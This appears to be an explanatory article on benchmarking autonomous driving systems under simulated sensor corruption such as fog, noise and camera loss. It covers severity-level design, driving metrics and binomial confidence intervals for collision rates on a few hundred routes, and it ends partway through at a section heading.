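# Testing autonomous driving systems under simulated sensor corruption: severity levels, paired comparison and what collision rates can show

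## What is tested when a driving system is run on corrupted sensor data?

An autonomous driving system turns readings from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and radar into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fog, darkness, electronic noise and camera failures degrade those readings. These conditions are hard to produce on demand in road tests, so researchers imitate them in software. They take sensor data from a recording or a simulator, add fog or noise or remove a camera, and measure how much worse the system drives than it did on the original data.

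A *corruption* is a controlled change to sensor data or other inputs that imitates weather, lighting, noise or a fault. Its *severity level* is its strength on an ordered scale. For example, fog might be a faint haze at level 1 and hide the car ahead at level 5. The *clean condition* is the same scenario with unaltered inputs.

### Where a corruption enters the system

Conventional driving systems run separate modules in sequence. One maps the lanes, others detect objects and predict their movement, and a planner uses the results to choose a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that later stages amplify noise from perception. Corruption in a camera image reaches the planner through the output of the earlier modules. If fog hides a cyclist, the planner receives a list of objects that omits the cyclist, rather than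 the foggy image itself.

End-to-end models replace the chain with one network, trained to map sensor data to a path. The path is usually a sequence of waypoints (x, y), the positions that the car should reach at fixed moments over the next few seconds. A tester sees the effect of a corruption mainly in this path. The two designs overlap, though. UniAD, a widely used end-to-end model, keeps internal stages for tracking, mapping and prediction, and a tester can score each of them. *RobustE2E* (2024), a benchmark, scored these stages under perturbations that included adversarial attacks. Averaged over all the perturbations, UniAD's tracking score fell from 0.576 to 0.148, while its lane mapping score fell by only about 5%. The error of the planned path rose from 1.08 m to 1.72 m.

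Vision-language-action models are end-to-end models built around a large language model. They take a text instruction and the vehicle's own state, such as speed and steering angle, in addition to images and sometimes lidar, so there are more inputs to corrupt. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupts both the sensor data and the prompts, for instance with confusing conversation inside the car.

A driving system that hardly uses its cameras can appear robust to corrupted images, because it loses little when the cameras fail. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, put driving questions to 12 vision-language models (models that read images and text) and then removed the images altogether. The scores stayed comparable to those with clean images, partly because about 79% of the answers on the car's own behaviour in the original question set were "Going Straight".

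### One test, step by step

*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) introduces an end-to-end driving model called BridgeAD and tests it on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. With clean images, BridgeAD's planned path lay on average 0.59 m from the path the human driver had taken, and 0.09% of its plans collided with another road user. With only the front view, the average distance rose to 0.68 m and the collision rate to 0.22%. With blank images in place of all the camera views, the figures were 2.76 m and 1.83%.

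The test compares runs on the same scenarios, so traffic or road layout cannot explain a difference in the results. Losing every camera view except the front one raised the error by 9 cm, or 15%, and losing all of them raised it by more than two metres. Error and collision rate can change by different proportions, since losing all but the front view also more than doubled the collision rate, although from a very small base.

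Larger studies repeat the corrupted run for many corruption types and several severity levels. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of corrupted driving clips, has 12 types at five levels, giving 60 corrupted conditions plus the clean one. It stores each clip's settings, such as rain density or exposure shift, so that another team can reproduce the degraded input exactly.

### Open loop, closed loop and what each measures

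The BridgeAD test was *open-loop*, meaning that the model predicted a trajectory from recorded data and its output did not change what happened next. If noise makes the model predict a path half a metre closer to the kerb, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives in a simulator or a vehicle, and each action changes what it sees next. The same error would bring the car closer to the kerb in the next image, and the test would show whether the system corrects itself or drifts further, which an open-loop test cannot show.

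Open-loop studies usually report two figures. *Trajectory error*, often written L2, is the distance in metres between predicted and recorded positions. Its mean over the prediction horizon is the average displacement error (ADE). If a prediction is off by 0.2 m after one second, 0.5 m after two and 1.1 m after three, its ADE over those points is 0.6 m. Research groups average in two different ways, so figures from separate papers may not be comparable.

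*Collision rate* is the share of frames, scenes or routes with a collision, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which unit was used. A frame is a single moment of recorded data, a scene is a recording of about 20 seconds, and a route is one simulated drive from start to goal. In an open-loop test, the evaluation software lays the planned path over the recorded positions of other road users, who can't react to it, and counts overlaps. Twelve overlaps in 6,019 frames make a rate of 0.2%. In a closed-loop test, the collision happens in the simulator, and the unit is usually the route. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives a collision rate of 70%, or seven routes out of ten, for a model called TransFuser++ under noise at severity 5. Much of the difference between 0.2% and 70% comes from the unit and the difficulty of the scenarios.

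Two further measures belong to closed-loop tests. The *success rate* is the share of routes that the system finishes in time and without any infraction. The *driving score* gives partial credit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, define it for n routes as

driving score = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where Rᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completed and each p is a penalty factor for one infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 without infractions, 63 after one red light and 44.1 after two. Three invented routes show how the measures fit together:

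| Route | Completed | Infractions | Route score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | none | 100 | yes |
| B | 100% | hits a vehicle | 60 | no |
| C | 40% | none, but the car stops for good | 40 | no |

The driving score is 66.7, the success rate is 33.3%, and collisions occur on 33.3% of routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a similar gap between driving score and success rate in real results, at 86.97 and 71.97% for one system. The driving score can also be the same for different failures. A car that finishes its route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops halfway without harming anyone. Simulated fog might cause either outcome, and the driving score alone would not show which one occurred.

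Bench2Drive, the benchmark for which Jia and colleagues wrote this definition, also reports efficiency and comfort. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that, across eight models, the comfort score correlated at r = 0.97 with the time the vehicle spent standing still. A corruption that made a system freeze could therefore improve its comfort score.

Some recent work uses the PDM Score, a compromise between the two kinds of test. *GridDriver* (2026) describes it as coming from a short simulation in which the car follows its planned path while other road users move as they did in the recording. The score covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. Unlike L2, it does not require the planned path to match the human driver's exactly.

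### The two main test beds

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The recording cars carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and annotators labelled the surrounding objects twice per second of driving. The validation set, which most open-loop planning tests use, contains 6,019 of these labelled frames from 150 scenes, or about 50 minutes of driving. Some protocols use fewer frames. *FactorDrive* (2026) drops the first three and last six of every scene, which lack a full history or future, and keeps 4,669. Jia and colleagues object that about 75% of the validation frames only require the car to continue straight ahead, which is also when a planner least needs a clear view.

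Bench2Drive, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues call the dominant closed-loop benchmark, runs in the widely used driving simulator CARLA. The benchmark has 220 routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one hazard, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and the routes total about 33 km. Jia and colleagues kept the routes short because penalties are multiplied together, so a few infractions on a route of several kilometres make the score vary widely.

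Systems drive much better on Bench2Drive than they did in 2024. In the original Bench2Drive paper, UniAD succeeded on fewer than 10% of the routes with clean inputs, so corruption could hardly lower its success rate further. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports clean driving scores of nearly 98 for its own system, which leaves room to measure a drop. Scores also depend on the benchmark version. The same paper reports that, on a held-out set of routes, the model AutoMoT alone scored 97.63 in version 0.0.3 and 87.16 in version 0.0.4, so a clean baseline from one version is of little use for judging a corrupted run from the other.

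The "clean" data in both test beds include some bad weather. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the labelled nuScenes frames and night for 11.6%, and the weather also varies across the Bench2Drive routes. Simulated fog may therefore be added to an image that already shows a wet road in the dark.

### From photographs to driving

The scheme of corruption types and severity levels comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. Each type had five severity levels, and the 75 resulting versions became known as ImageNet-C. They trained classifiers without these corruptions, then tested them on the clean images and every corrupted version. Driving perception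 benchmarks such as Robo3D and RoboBEV adopted this approach to test how well models locate objects around the car.

*RobustE2E* extended corruption testing to whole driving systems in 2024. It applied 17 corruption types to the nuScenes validation set and measured their effects on each stage of UniAD and a simpler model, ST-P3, through to the planned path. It reports 80 settings, although 17 types at five levels would make 85. Noise and weather did the most harm, and digital distortions such as JPEG compression the least.

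Since then, Xie and colleagues have added hardware and data-link faults, such as crashed cameras, lost frames and bit errors, and *RoboDriveVLM* has tested trajectory prediction by language-based models at three severity levels. *Lost in Fog* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for not measuring how a corruption affects such a model's reasoning and, through it, its trajectory. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) as well as accuracy. Fewer groups have moved beyond datasets towards road testing. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies camera and lidar perturbations to datasets, in hardware-in-the-loop tests (where the physical equipment runs on artificial inputs), and on a vehicle that drives itself. It notes that little work of the last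 kind exists.

### Corruptions and attacks

An adversarial attack also alters the input, but the attacker searches for the alteration that does the most damage to one particular model, often with access to its internal workings. A corruption takes no account of the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas for a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y:

corruption robustness = E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

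adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness is the average chance of a correct answer over a set C of corruptions, each of which should be weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the chance of a correct answer under the worst change δ within a small limit b. ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruption types equally, so its average does not reflect how often each type occurs in real conditions.

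The distinction between corruptions and adversarial attacks matters when reading results. In *RobustE2E*, the corruptions did much less damage than the attacks. Its closed-loop runs in CARLA, where the driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, and its trials with a small robot car used adversarial noise, so they don't directly measure the effects of fog or a dirty lens. Papers also don't always keep the two terms separate. *RESBev* (2026) lists two attack methods, FGSM and PGD, as corruptions, alongside fog, brightness and lost frames.

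### Questions a test might answer

Many studies test which of two systems degrades less. Both systems must then face the same scenarios and the same corruptions. The realism of simulated fog, for example, matters less, provided that the fog does not favour one system. In *RobustE2E*, trajectory error across the perturbations grew by nearly 60% for UniAD and by more than 80% for ST-P3.

An engineer may instead want to find the severity at which a system fails, which requires testing several levels on a scale with some physical meaning. For example, *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the car's control commands in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive and obtained a driving score of 75.6 at 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000, where the car completed only about two routes in 220 without an infraction. The system made its next decision only after the delayed command had taken effect, so a longer delay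 also meant fewer decisions per second, and even this scale mixes two effects.

How safe the vehicle would be on the road is much harder to establish. That depends on how often fog or a lost camera occurs in real driving, how closely the simulated version resembles the real one, and the mix of situations the vehicle meets. Both test beds deliberately use a selective mix. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand because they were interesting, and Bench2Drive puts a hazard into every 150 m. Converting seven collisions in ten such routes into a rate per kilometre of ordinary driving would require knowing how often a driver meets such a hazard in such conditions.

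## How should severity levels be set?

In most benchmarks, a severity level is a preset value of one or more parameters in the program that produces the corruption. The designers usually fix three or five such values for each type. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, use three, which they name Easy, Moderate and Hard. Their benchmark, MapBench, measures how well models draw a map of lanes and crossings from nuScenes data. Some of its settings are:

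| Corruption | Parameter | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness (camera) | brightness factor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fog (camera) | thickness, smoothness | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 1.5 | 3.0, 1.4 |
| Fewer colours (camera) | bits | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Camera crash | cameras lost, out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fog (lidar) | coefficient beta | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Missing beams (lidar) | beams removed | 8 | 16 | 24 |

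The corruption types have no common unit of severity. Moderate fog and the loss of four cameras have the same label only because each is the middle setting on its own list. A five-level scheme has the same problem. *RCP-Bench*, which tests perception shared between vehicles, applies 14 corruption types at five levels, and its level 3 noise and level 3 fog have the same number only because each is third on its own list.

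The effect of raising the severity level differs between corruptions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in images, has three levels for each of 23 corruptions. Blurring the distant part of the image raised the models' error by 18% at the lowest level and 182% at the highest, but the difference between levels was much smaller for several other corruptions. In *SwordBench* (2026), an image-recognition model visibly lost accuracy from level 3 under one kind of ImageNet-C noise but only from level 4 under another.

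Severity levels don't transfer between benchmarks. The strongest Gaussian noise in *CrowdCC*, its "High" setting, has a standard deviation of 0.05. If that refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, it equals about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. The noise in *Lost in Fog* ranges from 10 to 70, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, so the "High" setting in *CrowdCC* would be near the bottom of that range.

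A tester can give severity levels a meaning beyond their order by tying them to a physical unit, to what people can see in the image, or to a reference system's loss.

### Physical units

Fog has an obvious unit, the distance at which objects are still visible. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, offer 666 simulated driving scenes in clear air and at three fog densities. Like most fog simulators, theirs uses the atmospheric scattering model, also known as Koschmieder's law. For each pixel,

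I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the extinction coefficient, which gives the density of the fog per metre. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. As t falls, the pixel takes on the colour of the fog.

The conversion from β to visibility takes two steps. Consider a black object in front of a foggy horizon of brightness A. Since J = 0, its pixel has brightness A(1 − t), and its contrast with the horizon is (A − A(1 − t)) / A = t. Contrast therefore shrinks as e^(−βd). The visibility V is the distance at which it reaches a fixed threshold. With the 5% threshold that Panwar and colleagues use,

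e^(−βV) = 0.05, so V = ln(20) / β ≈ 3.0 / β

At a 5% contrast threshold, fog with an extinction coefficient β of 0.03 per metre has a visibility V of 100 m. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses a 2% threshold, for which V = 3.912 / β, and the same fog has a visibility of 130 m. A visibility in metres is therefore ambiguous unless the threshold is also given.

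Expressing fog density as visibility in metres makes the differences between benchmarks obvious. *FogDrive* uses densities of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which give visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Foggy Cityscapes, an older dataset, uses 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, or about 600, 300 and 150 m, so its densest fog is roughly as thick as the lightest fog in *FogDrive*.

The conversion also exposes mistakes. *Lost in Fog* equates a coefficient of 0.3 with about 500 m of visibility and 0.7 with about 100 m, but by the formula, 0.3 per metre would mean 10 m. Changing the unit of length doesn't explain the discrepancy. Visibility is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so going from 0.3 to 0.7 should divide visibility by 2.3 in any unit, not by five.

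Physical units also make it possible to simulate the same fog for different sensors. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the signal returning from range R falls as e^(−2βR), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient. Panwar and colleagues use the same coefficients for camera and lidar. They leave radar unaltered because its wavelength, about 4 mm, is far larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens it. In *RoboDriveVLM*, by contrast, the camera fog levels are presets 1, 3 and 5 of an image library, and the lidar levels are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. The camera presets have no value in metres, so nobody can tell whether the "hard" images and the "hard" lidar scans show the same fog.

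A physical unit doesn't predict how much harm a corruption does either. Fauzan and Surya showed 1,000 everyday photographs to five small vision-language models and asked what object was in a marked box. They estimated that ImageNet-C fog levels 1 to 5 reduce image contrast as much as fog with median visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its clean value at all five levels, and fell halfway to chance only at visibilities of 12 to 16 m. The objects were close to the camera, with a median scene depth of about 14 m. In *FogDrive*, where the task is to find vehicles up to 100 m away, fog with a visibility of 165 m reduced a detector's accuracy by 19%. The harm depends on the visibility relative to the distance of the objects that the system needs to see.

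Fauzan and Surya's visibility values in metres are also uncertain, because they estimated depth from single photographs. If all the depths are wrong by some factor, all the visibilities are wrong by the same factor. In a simulator, the tester can read the true depth directly.

Many corruptions have their own physical parameter, such as a delay in milliseconds or a position error in metres. Others, such as JPEG compression, don't correspond to anything outside the computer. There is also no common physical unit for comparing 100 m of fog with a noise level.

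### Image similarity and human limits

Image similarity would provide a common scale for all camera corruptions. The tester measures how much the corrupted image differs from the clean one and assigns the same severity level to equal differences. Two standard measures are PSNR, which depends on the average squared difference between pixels, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

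An image-similarity measure such as SSIM may order the levels of a single corruption correctly. In *FogDrive*, SSIM against the clean image fell from 0.746 to 0.712 and then 0.662 as the fog thickened, and detection accuracy also fell. But SSIM does not reliably predict accuracy across different kinds of image change. An old method for removing fog lowered the SSIM of lightly fogged images from 0.746 to 0.648, yet raised the detector's accuracy from 0.561 to 0.627. A neural network raised the SSIM of the same images to 0.890, but the detector's accuracy on them was only 0.609.

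*RCP-Bench* compared corruptions by how much they shift the distribution of pixel values. Noise shifted it least but harmed detection considerably. The paper also says that snow and colour reduction shifted it clearly but did the least harm, though its results for one simulated dataset support this only for colour reduction. For a model called AttFuse, the relative corruption error (higher is worse) was 30 for colour reduction, 75 for Gaussian noise and 83 for snow.

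The choice of statistic can reverse a severity scale. Fauzan and Surya had planned to match fog levels by the spread of brightness values in the image. By that measure, ImageNet-C fog at level 5 corresponded to better visibility than at level 1 (152 m against 128 m), because the simulated haze adds its own pattern to the image. With the measure they used instead, still only 52% of the images became steadily foggier from level 1 to level 5.

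Human perception is a more meaningful reference point. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) uses experiments with people to find how much an image can change before their performance suffers, then requires a vision system to tolerate the same range. For instance, the system might have to keep its labels under added frost as long as the measured visual change is at most 0.91. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used a simpler method in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They increased each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last intelligible strength as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

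Setting level 5 at the limit of what a person can make out gives it the same meaning for every corruption. But that limit depends on who is looking and for how long. A researcher with plenty of time to study a still image may recognise a pedestrian whom a driver would miss. People also do not naturally perceive lidar data. The method is better for setting the top of the scale than the levels in between, because equal steps in the corruption parameter may not be equal steps in difficulty.

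### The loss of a reference system

A tester can also define levels by their effect on a detector. In *FogDrive*, a detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 in light, moderate and dense fog, losses of 19%, 34% and 61%. A tester could adjust every other corruption until it caused the same losses in the same detector, so that level 1 noise, darkness and fog would each lower its score by 19%. This method works for any corruption and any sensor, and it guarantees that the levels have different effects, at least on the detector used to set them.

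Setting severity levels by how much a reference system's performance drops is circular. The reference system loses 19% at level 1 because the tester chose level 1 to produce that loss, so the scale can't show whether fog is harder than noise. The scale also builds the reference system's weaknesses into the test. If the reference is unusually sensitive to noise, very faint noise will count as level 3, and other systems will look robust to noise because they receive so little of it.

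The scale also does not describe difficulty for other kinds of system. Panwar and colleagues trained a separate detector on each fog density and tested it at that density. The detectors scored 0.693 on clear images, 0.716 in moderate fog and 0.647 in dense fog. At the "61% level", the detector trained on dense fog therefore scored only about 6.5% lower than the one trained on clear images. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog also hides distracting background, which may be why the detector for moderate fog did slightly better than the one for clear images.

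Testers more often use a reference system to scale scores than to set corruption parameters. Hao and colleagues divide each model's errors under a corruption, summed over the three levels, by those of a baseline model. This makes the results comparable but does not define what a level means. It is safer to report a reference system's performance loss alongside a physical parameter than to define the level by that loss.

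### One scale for thirteen faults

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, put eight camera faults and five lidar faults on one scale. The program that corrupts an image or a lidar scan also produces a mask M, which assigns a number to each pixel or cell. Zero means untouched, one means destroyed, and values in between mean partial damage. The severity is the average of the mask in percent:

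K = 100 × mean(M)

The K scale combines the affected area with the degree of damage. Mud that completely hides a fifth of the image gives K = 20%, and so does a faint change to the whole image if the designers rate it as 0.2 at every pixel. The degree of damage is a judgement built into the program. The scale also leaves out position, although mud over the road ahead matters more than mud over the sky.

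The study's measurements suggest that equal K does not mean equal difficulty. Its driving system learned to estimate how unreliable each part of its input is. Night-like darkness at K = 60% raised the camera's estimate to 7 times its clean value, and overexposed spots at K = 70% raised it to 23 times. A blocked lidar sector at K = 64% raised the lidar's estimate to 38 times its clean value. These estimates are not driving errors, but they would probably be closer together if K captured difficulty.

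In open-loop predictions with both sensors partly masked, a version of the system that ignored input reliability had its largest planning error, about 1.3 m, near K = 50%, although the test ran up to about 90%. Past some point, more damage may therefore reduce error, perhaps because a half-readable image misleads a planner more than an almost empty one.

In the closed-loop tests, Tao and colleagues drove 36 CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 km, with corrupted cameras, corrupted lidar or both. Their system's driving scores were 42.6, 44.9 and 38.2 respectively, against 32.1, 36.4 and 24.5 for TransFuser, an established model. The results table has no clean condition and does not separate the scores by K, so it shows which system drove better under corruption but not how much corruption lowered either system's score, or at what severity.

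### Spacing, persistence and range

Severity levels are informative when performance changes between them. ImageNet-C's fog levels 3 and 4, at 67 and 65 m, are nearly the same test. Fauzan and Surya used eight levels, each with half the visibility of the one before, from 250 m to just under 2 m. Since transmission depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, each halving changes contrast as much as doubling every distance in the scene. Equal steps in β would crowd the dense end, since coefficients of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 give visibilities of 150, 75, 50, 37 and 30 m. Halving also spreads the points well for fitting a curve.

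A small pilot run can show where performance drops. Fauzan and Surya ran a pilot on 200 images, then extended their range to denser fog. They fixed the new levels before running any model on the full set, which kept them from choosing levels that favoured a result.

A severity scale needs a level close to zero. *DRIVE-C* sets its level 1 at 0.08 on a normalised scale, a barely perceptible change. Running the clean data through the corruption program at zero strength is also worthwhile. If the system then drives worse than it does on the original data, the cause is the processing, for example a second round of image compression.

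At the other end, at least one level should make an ordinary system fail. Otherwise, similar scores at every level could mean either that the system is robust or that the test is too weak. In Fauzan and Surya's study, accuracy pooled across models and tasks varied by only 2.2 percentage points over the ImageNet-C fog levels, against 55.4 points over their own range. Accuracy in the densest fog was no higher than on a blank grey image. Testing with blank images shows how low a score can go when the cameras provide no information.

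Some corruptions, such as electronic noise, change with every frame, while others, such as mud on a lens, can last for a whole drive. Tao and colleagues draw one camera fault and one lidar fault per route and apply them to every frame. If a test instead drew a new severity for each frame, a system that uses earlier frames could compensate for the bad ones, and the test would understate the effect of a lasting fault.

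Hao and colleagues provide a partial comparison of persistent and intermittent camera faults. Their "camera crash" removes 2, 4 or 5 of six cameras continuously, while their "frame lost" drops images at random with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so the average share of missing images is the same. For a model that combines camera and lidar, map accuracy fell from 62.5 to 39.1 with crashed cameras and to 36.3 with lost frames. The intermittent fault did slightly more harm, so persistence does not always make a test harder. In a different test, they corrupted each lidar scan independently before merging successive scans, and they warn that this inconsistency over time may bias the results.

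Severity can also change during a recording, as when a car drives into a fog bank. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* includes a test in which image contrast changes over time.

A simulated corruption should affect the same cameras that its cause would affect in reality. Weather reaches all the cameras at once, so *Lost in Fog* applies each corruption to all views simultaneously. Dirt usually affects only one lens. The program should also generate random noise identically for both systems in a comparison. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* derives its position noise from each frame's identifier and a fixed seed, so systems with and without adaptation receive the same errors.

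**Beyond the training range.** Many systems are trained on corrupted data, so testing them at severities they were trained on partly measures how well the training worked. Tao and colleagues list the severity range used in training for every fault and deliberately exceed some of these ranges in testing. Their system was trained with up to 25% of the lidar data blocked and tested with 64% blocked. For mud on the camera, the figures were 30% and 59%. At these higher severities, the system's estimate of its unreliability still rose strongly, as a safety monitor would need. Tao and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how the system would respond to real faults.

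### Is the scenario still solvable?

A collision under heavy corruption counts against a system only if a better system could have avoided it. Lambertenghi and colleagues dropped 6 of their 38 types of image change, including rotations and mirror images, because even a person could not always derive a valid driving command from the result. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the object to be recognised is often hidden at that level. *RCP-Bench* omits the camera-crash corruption for a dataset in which each participant has only one camera.

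Labels can also become unfair. *FogDrive* labels vehicles up to 100 m away, but visibility in its dense fog is 50 m. A camera-based detector that misses a car at 80 m is counted as wrong, although it could not reasonably be expected to see the car.

Closed-loop tests can use two separate checks. In the first, an expert program with full access to the simulator's data drives the route. If it crashes or runs out of time, the scenario is faulty. The expert doesn't use the cameras, so fog in the images can't affect its result at any severity. The second check is whether the corrupted images still contain enough information to drive safely. People can watch the corrupted video and decide at each moment whether to go, slow down or stop. Alternatively, the tester can hide every object beyond the visibility distance from the expert and see whether it still finishes safely.

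These checks may show that the right response is to slow down. A car needs the distance

d = v × r + v² / (2a)

to stop from speed v, with reaction time r and braking deceleration a. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with r = 1 s and a = 6 m/s², that is 30 m. If the car can only detect an obstacle at 15 m, it has to drive at about 31 km/h. Under the usual rules it could then lose its success on the route by exceeding the time limit, while a car that kept its speed and happened to meet no obstacle would succeed. The time limit should therefore rise with the severity.

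At the highest levels the right response may be to stop, preferably away from moving traffic. The tester has to decide before the runs which levels these are, and score a controlled stop as a success only at those levels. Otherwise a system that never moves would score well. Fauzan and Surya had the same problem when they let their models answer "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 m, four of the five models sensibly chose this on 85% to 97% of the identification questions. The fifth also chose it on 96% of the clean images.

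### A five-level scale for fog

The following design is for simulated daytime city routes, driven at up to 50 km/h by a car with cameras and lidar. Visibility uses the 5% threshold.

| Level | Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 30 m | Lidar signal left at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear, same program | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 400 m | 0.0075 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 200 m | 0.015 | 64% | 41% |
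| 3 | 100 m | 0.030 | 41% | 17% |
| 4 | 50 m | 0.060 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 25 m | 0.120 | 2.7% | 0.07% |

The table gives contrast at 30 m because that is the stopping distance from 50 km/h. Level 1 should barely affect performance, and a large loss there points to an error in the program or an unusually fragile system. Levels 3 and 4 match the moderate and dense fog in *FogDrive*, where a detector without fog training lost 34% and 61% of its accuracy, so many systems probably start to fail around these levels. At level 5, an obstacle 30 m ahead has less than 5% of its contrast, and a car that keeps to 50 km/h can't reliably stop in time. A car that slows to about 30 km/h only needs to detect the obstacle at 15 m, where it has the same 17% contrast as at 30 m in level 4. The time limit at level 5 should allow for this slower speed.

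The remaining settings follow from the choices above:

- The simulator supplies the true depth of each pixel. The fog brightness A is 0.8 of the maximum, the value that Fauzan and Surya use, and the program applies the formula to linear light intensities before it converts them back to an ordinary image. Night routes would need a lower A, or the fog would glow.
- All cameras and the lidar use the same β. Radar data stay unaltered.
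- The density is constant along each route. A separate series can let it change from level 1 to level 4 during the drive, to imitate a fog bank.
- The routes have clear weather to begin with, so that the simulated fog does not add to existing rain or mist.
- Each route has a fixed seed for the random parts of the lidar fog, and every system under test uses it.
- Two further runs complete the set, one with the original data and one with blank camera images.
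- The tester publishes the fog densities on which each system trained, if known, and the loss of one openly available detector at each level.

The visibilities would change with the task. On a motorway at 120 km/h, the stopping distance under the same assumptions is about 126 m, roughly four times as long, and a scale from 1,600 m down to 100 m would cover the same range of difficulty. No choice of levels can settle whether simulated fog of a given visibility affects a system as real fog does.

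## What can a collision rate from a few hundred runs show?

Suppose a tester runs one driving system on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive twice, once in clear air and once at a chosen fog level. In this invented example, the car collides on 10 routes in clear air and 22 in fog, so its collision rate rises from 4.5% to 10%. The clear-air count is realistic, since Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOVER*, ran their driving model on the same routes without corruption and counted nine routes with a vehicle collision and one with a pedestrian collision.

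The two percentages describe the routes the system drove. The tester usually wants to know how often it would collide on other routes of the same kind, and 220 routes are only enough to estimate that rate within a range.

### From a count to a range

Each route gives a yes/no outcome: the car collided or it didn't. A route with two collisions counts once. If the long-run collision rate is p and the routes are independent of one another, the number of collisions in n routes follows the binomial distribution:

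P(k collisions) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k routes out of n. The average count is np and its standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). A system with a true collision rate of 5% would average 11 collisions in 220 routes, with a standard deviation of 3.2. In about 19 tests out of 20, the count would be between 5 and 17, so the same system could have a measured rate of 2.3% in one test and 7.7% in the next.

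A confidence interval reverses this reasoning, from the observed count to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. The Wilson interval keeps every value of p for which the observed rate p̂ is at most 1.96 standard deviations away:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) / n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Solving this for p gives the two limits:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

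For 10 collisions in 220 routes, the numerator is 0.0542 ± 0.0289 and the denominator is 1.0175, so the interval is 2.5% to 8.2%. For the 22 collisions in fog, it is 6.7% to 14.7%.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the binomial formula directly. With 10 collisions, its lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is, but it is usually a little wider than necessary. It runs from 2.2% to 8.2% for the clean run and from 6.4% to 14.8% for the run in fog.

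| Collisions in 220 routes | Observed rate | Wilson | Exact | Textbook formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.7% | 0% to 1.7% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.5% | 0.01% to 2.5% | −0.4% to 1.3% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.5% to 8.2% | 2.2% to 8.2% | 1.8% to 7.3% |
| 22 | 10% | 6.7% to 14.7% | 6.4% to 14.8% | 6.0% to 14.0% |

The same formulas apply to success rates. Li and colleagues report success on 198 of the 220 routes, or 90.0%, which gives a Wilson interval of 85.3% to 93.3%. The published success rates of two strong competitors, 89.25% and 86.80%, are inside this interval, while SimLingo, an older model, is far below it at 67.27%. A single run of Bench2Drive can therefore separate a good system from a mediocre one, but it can't rank systems that are two or three points apart.

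### Why the textbook interval fails for rare events

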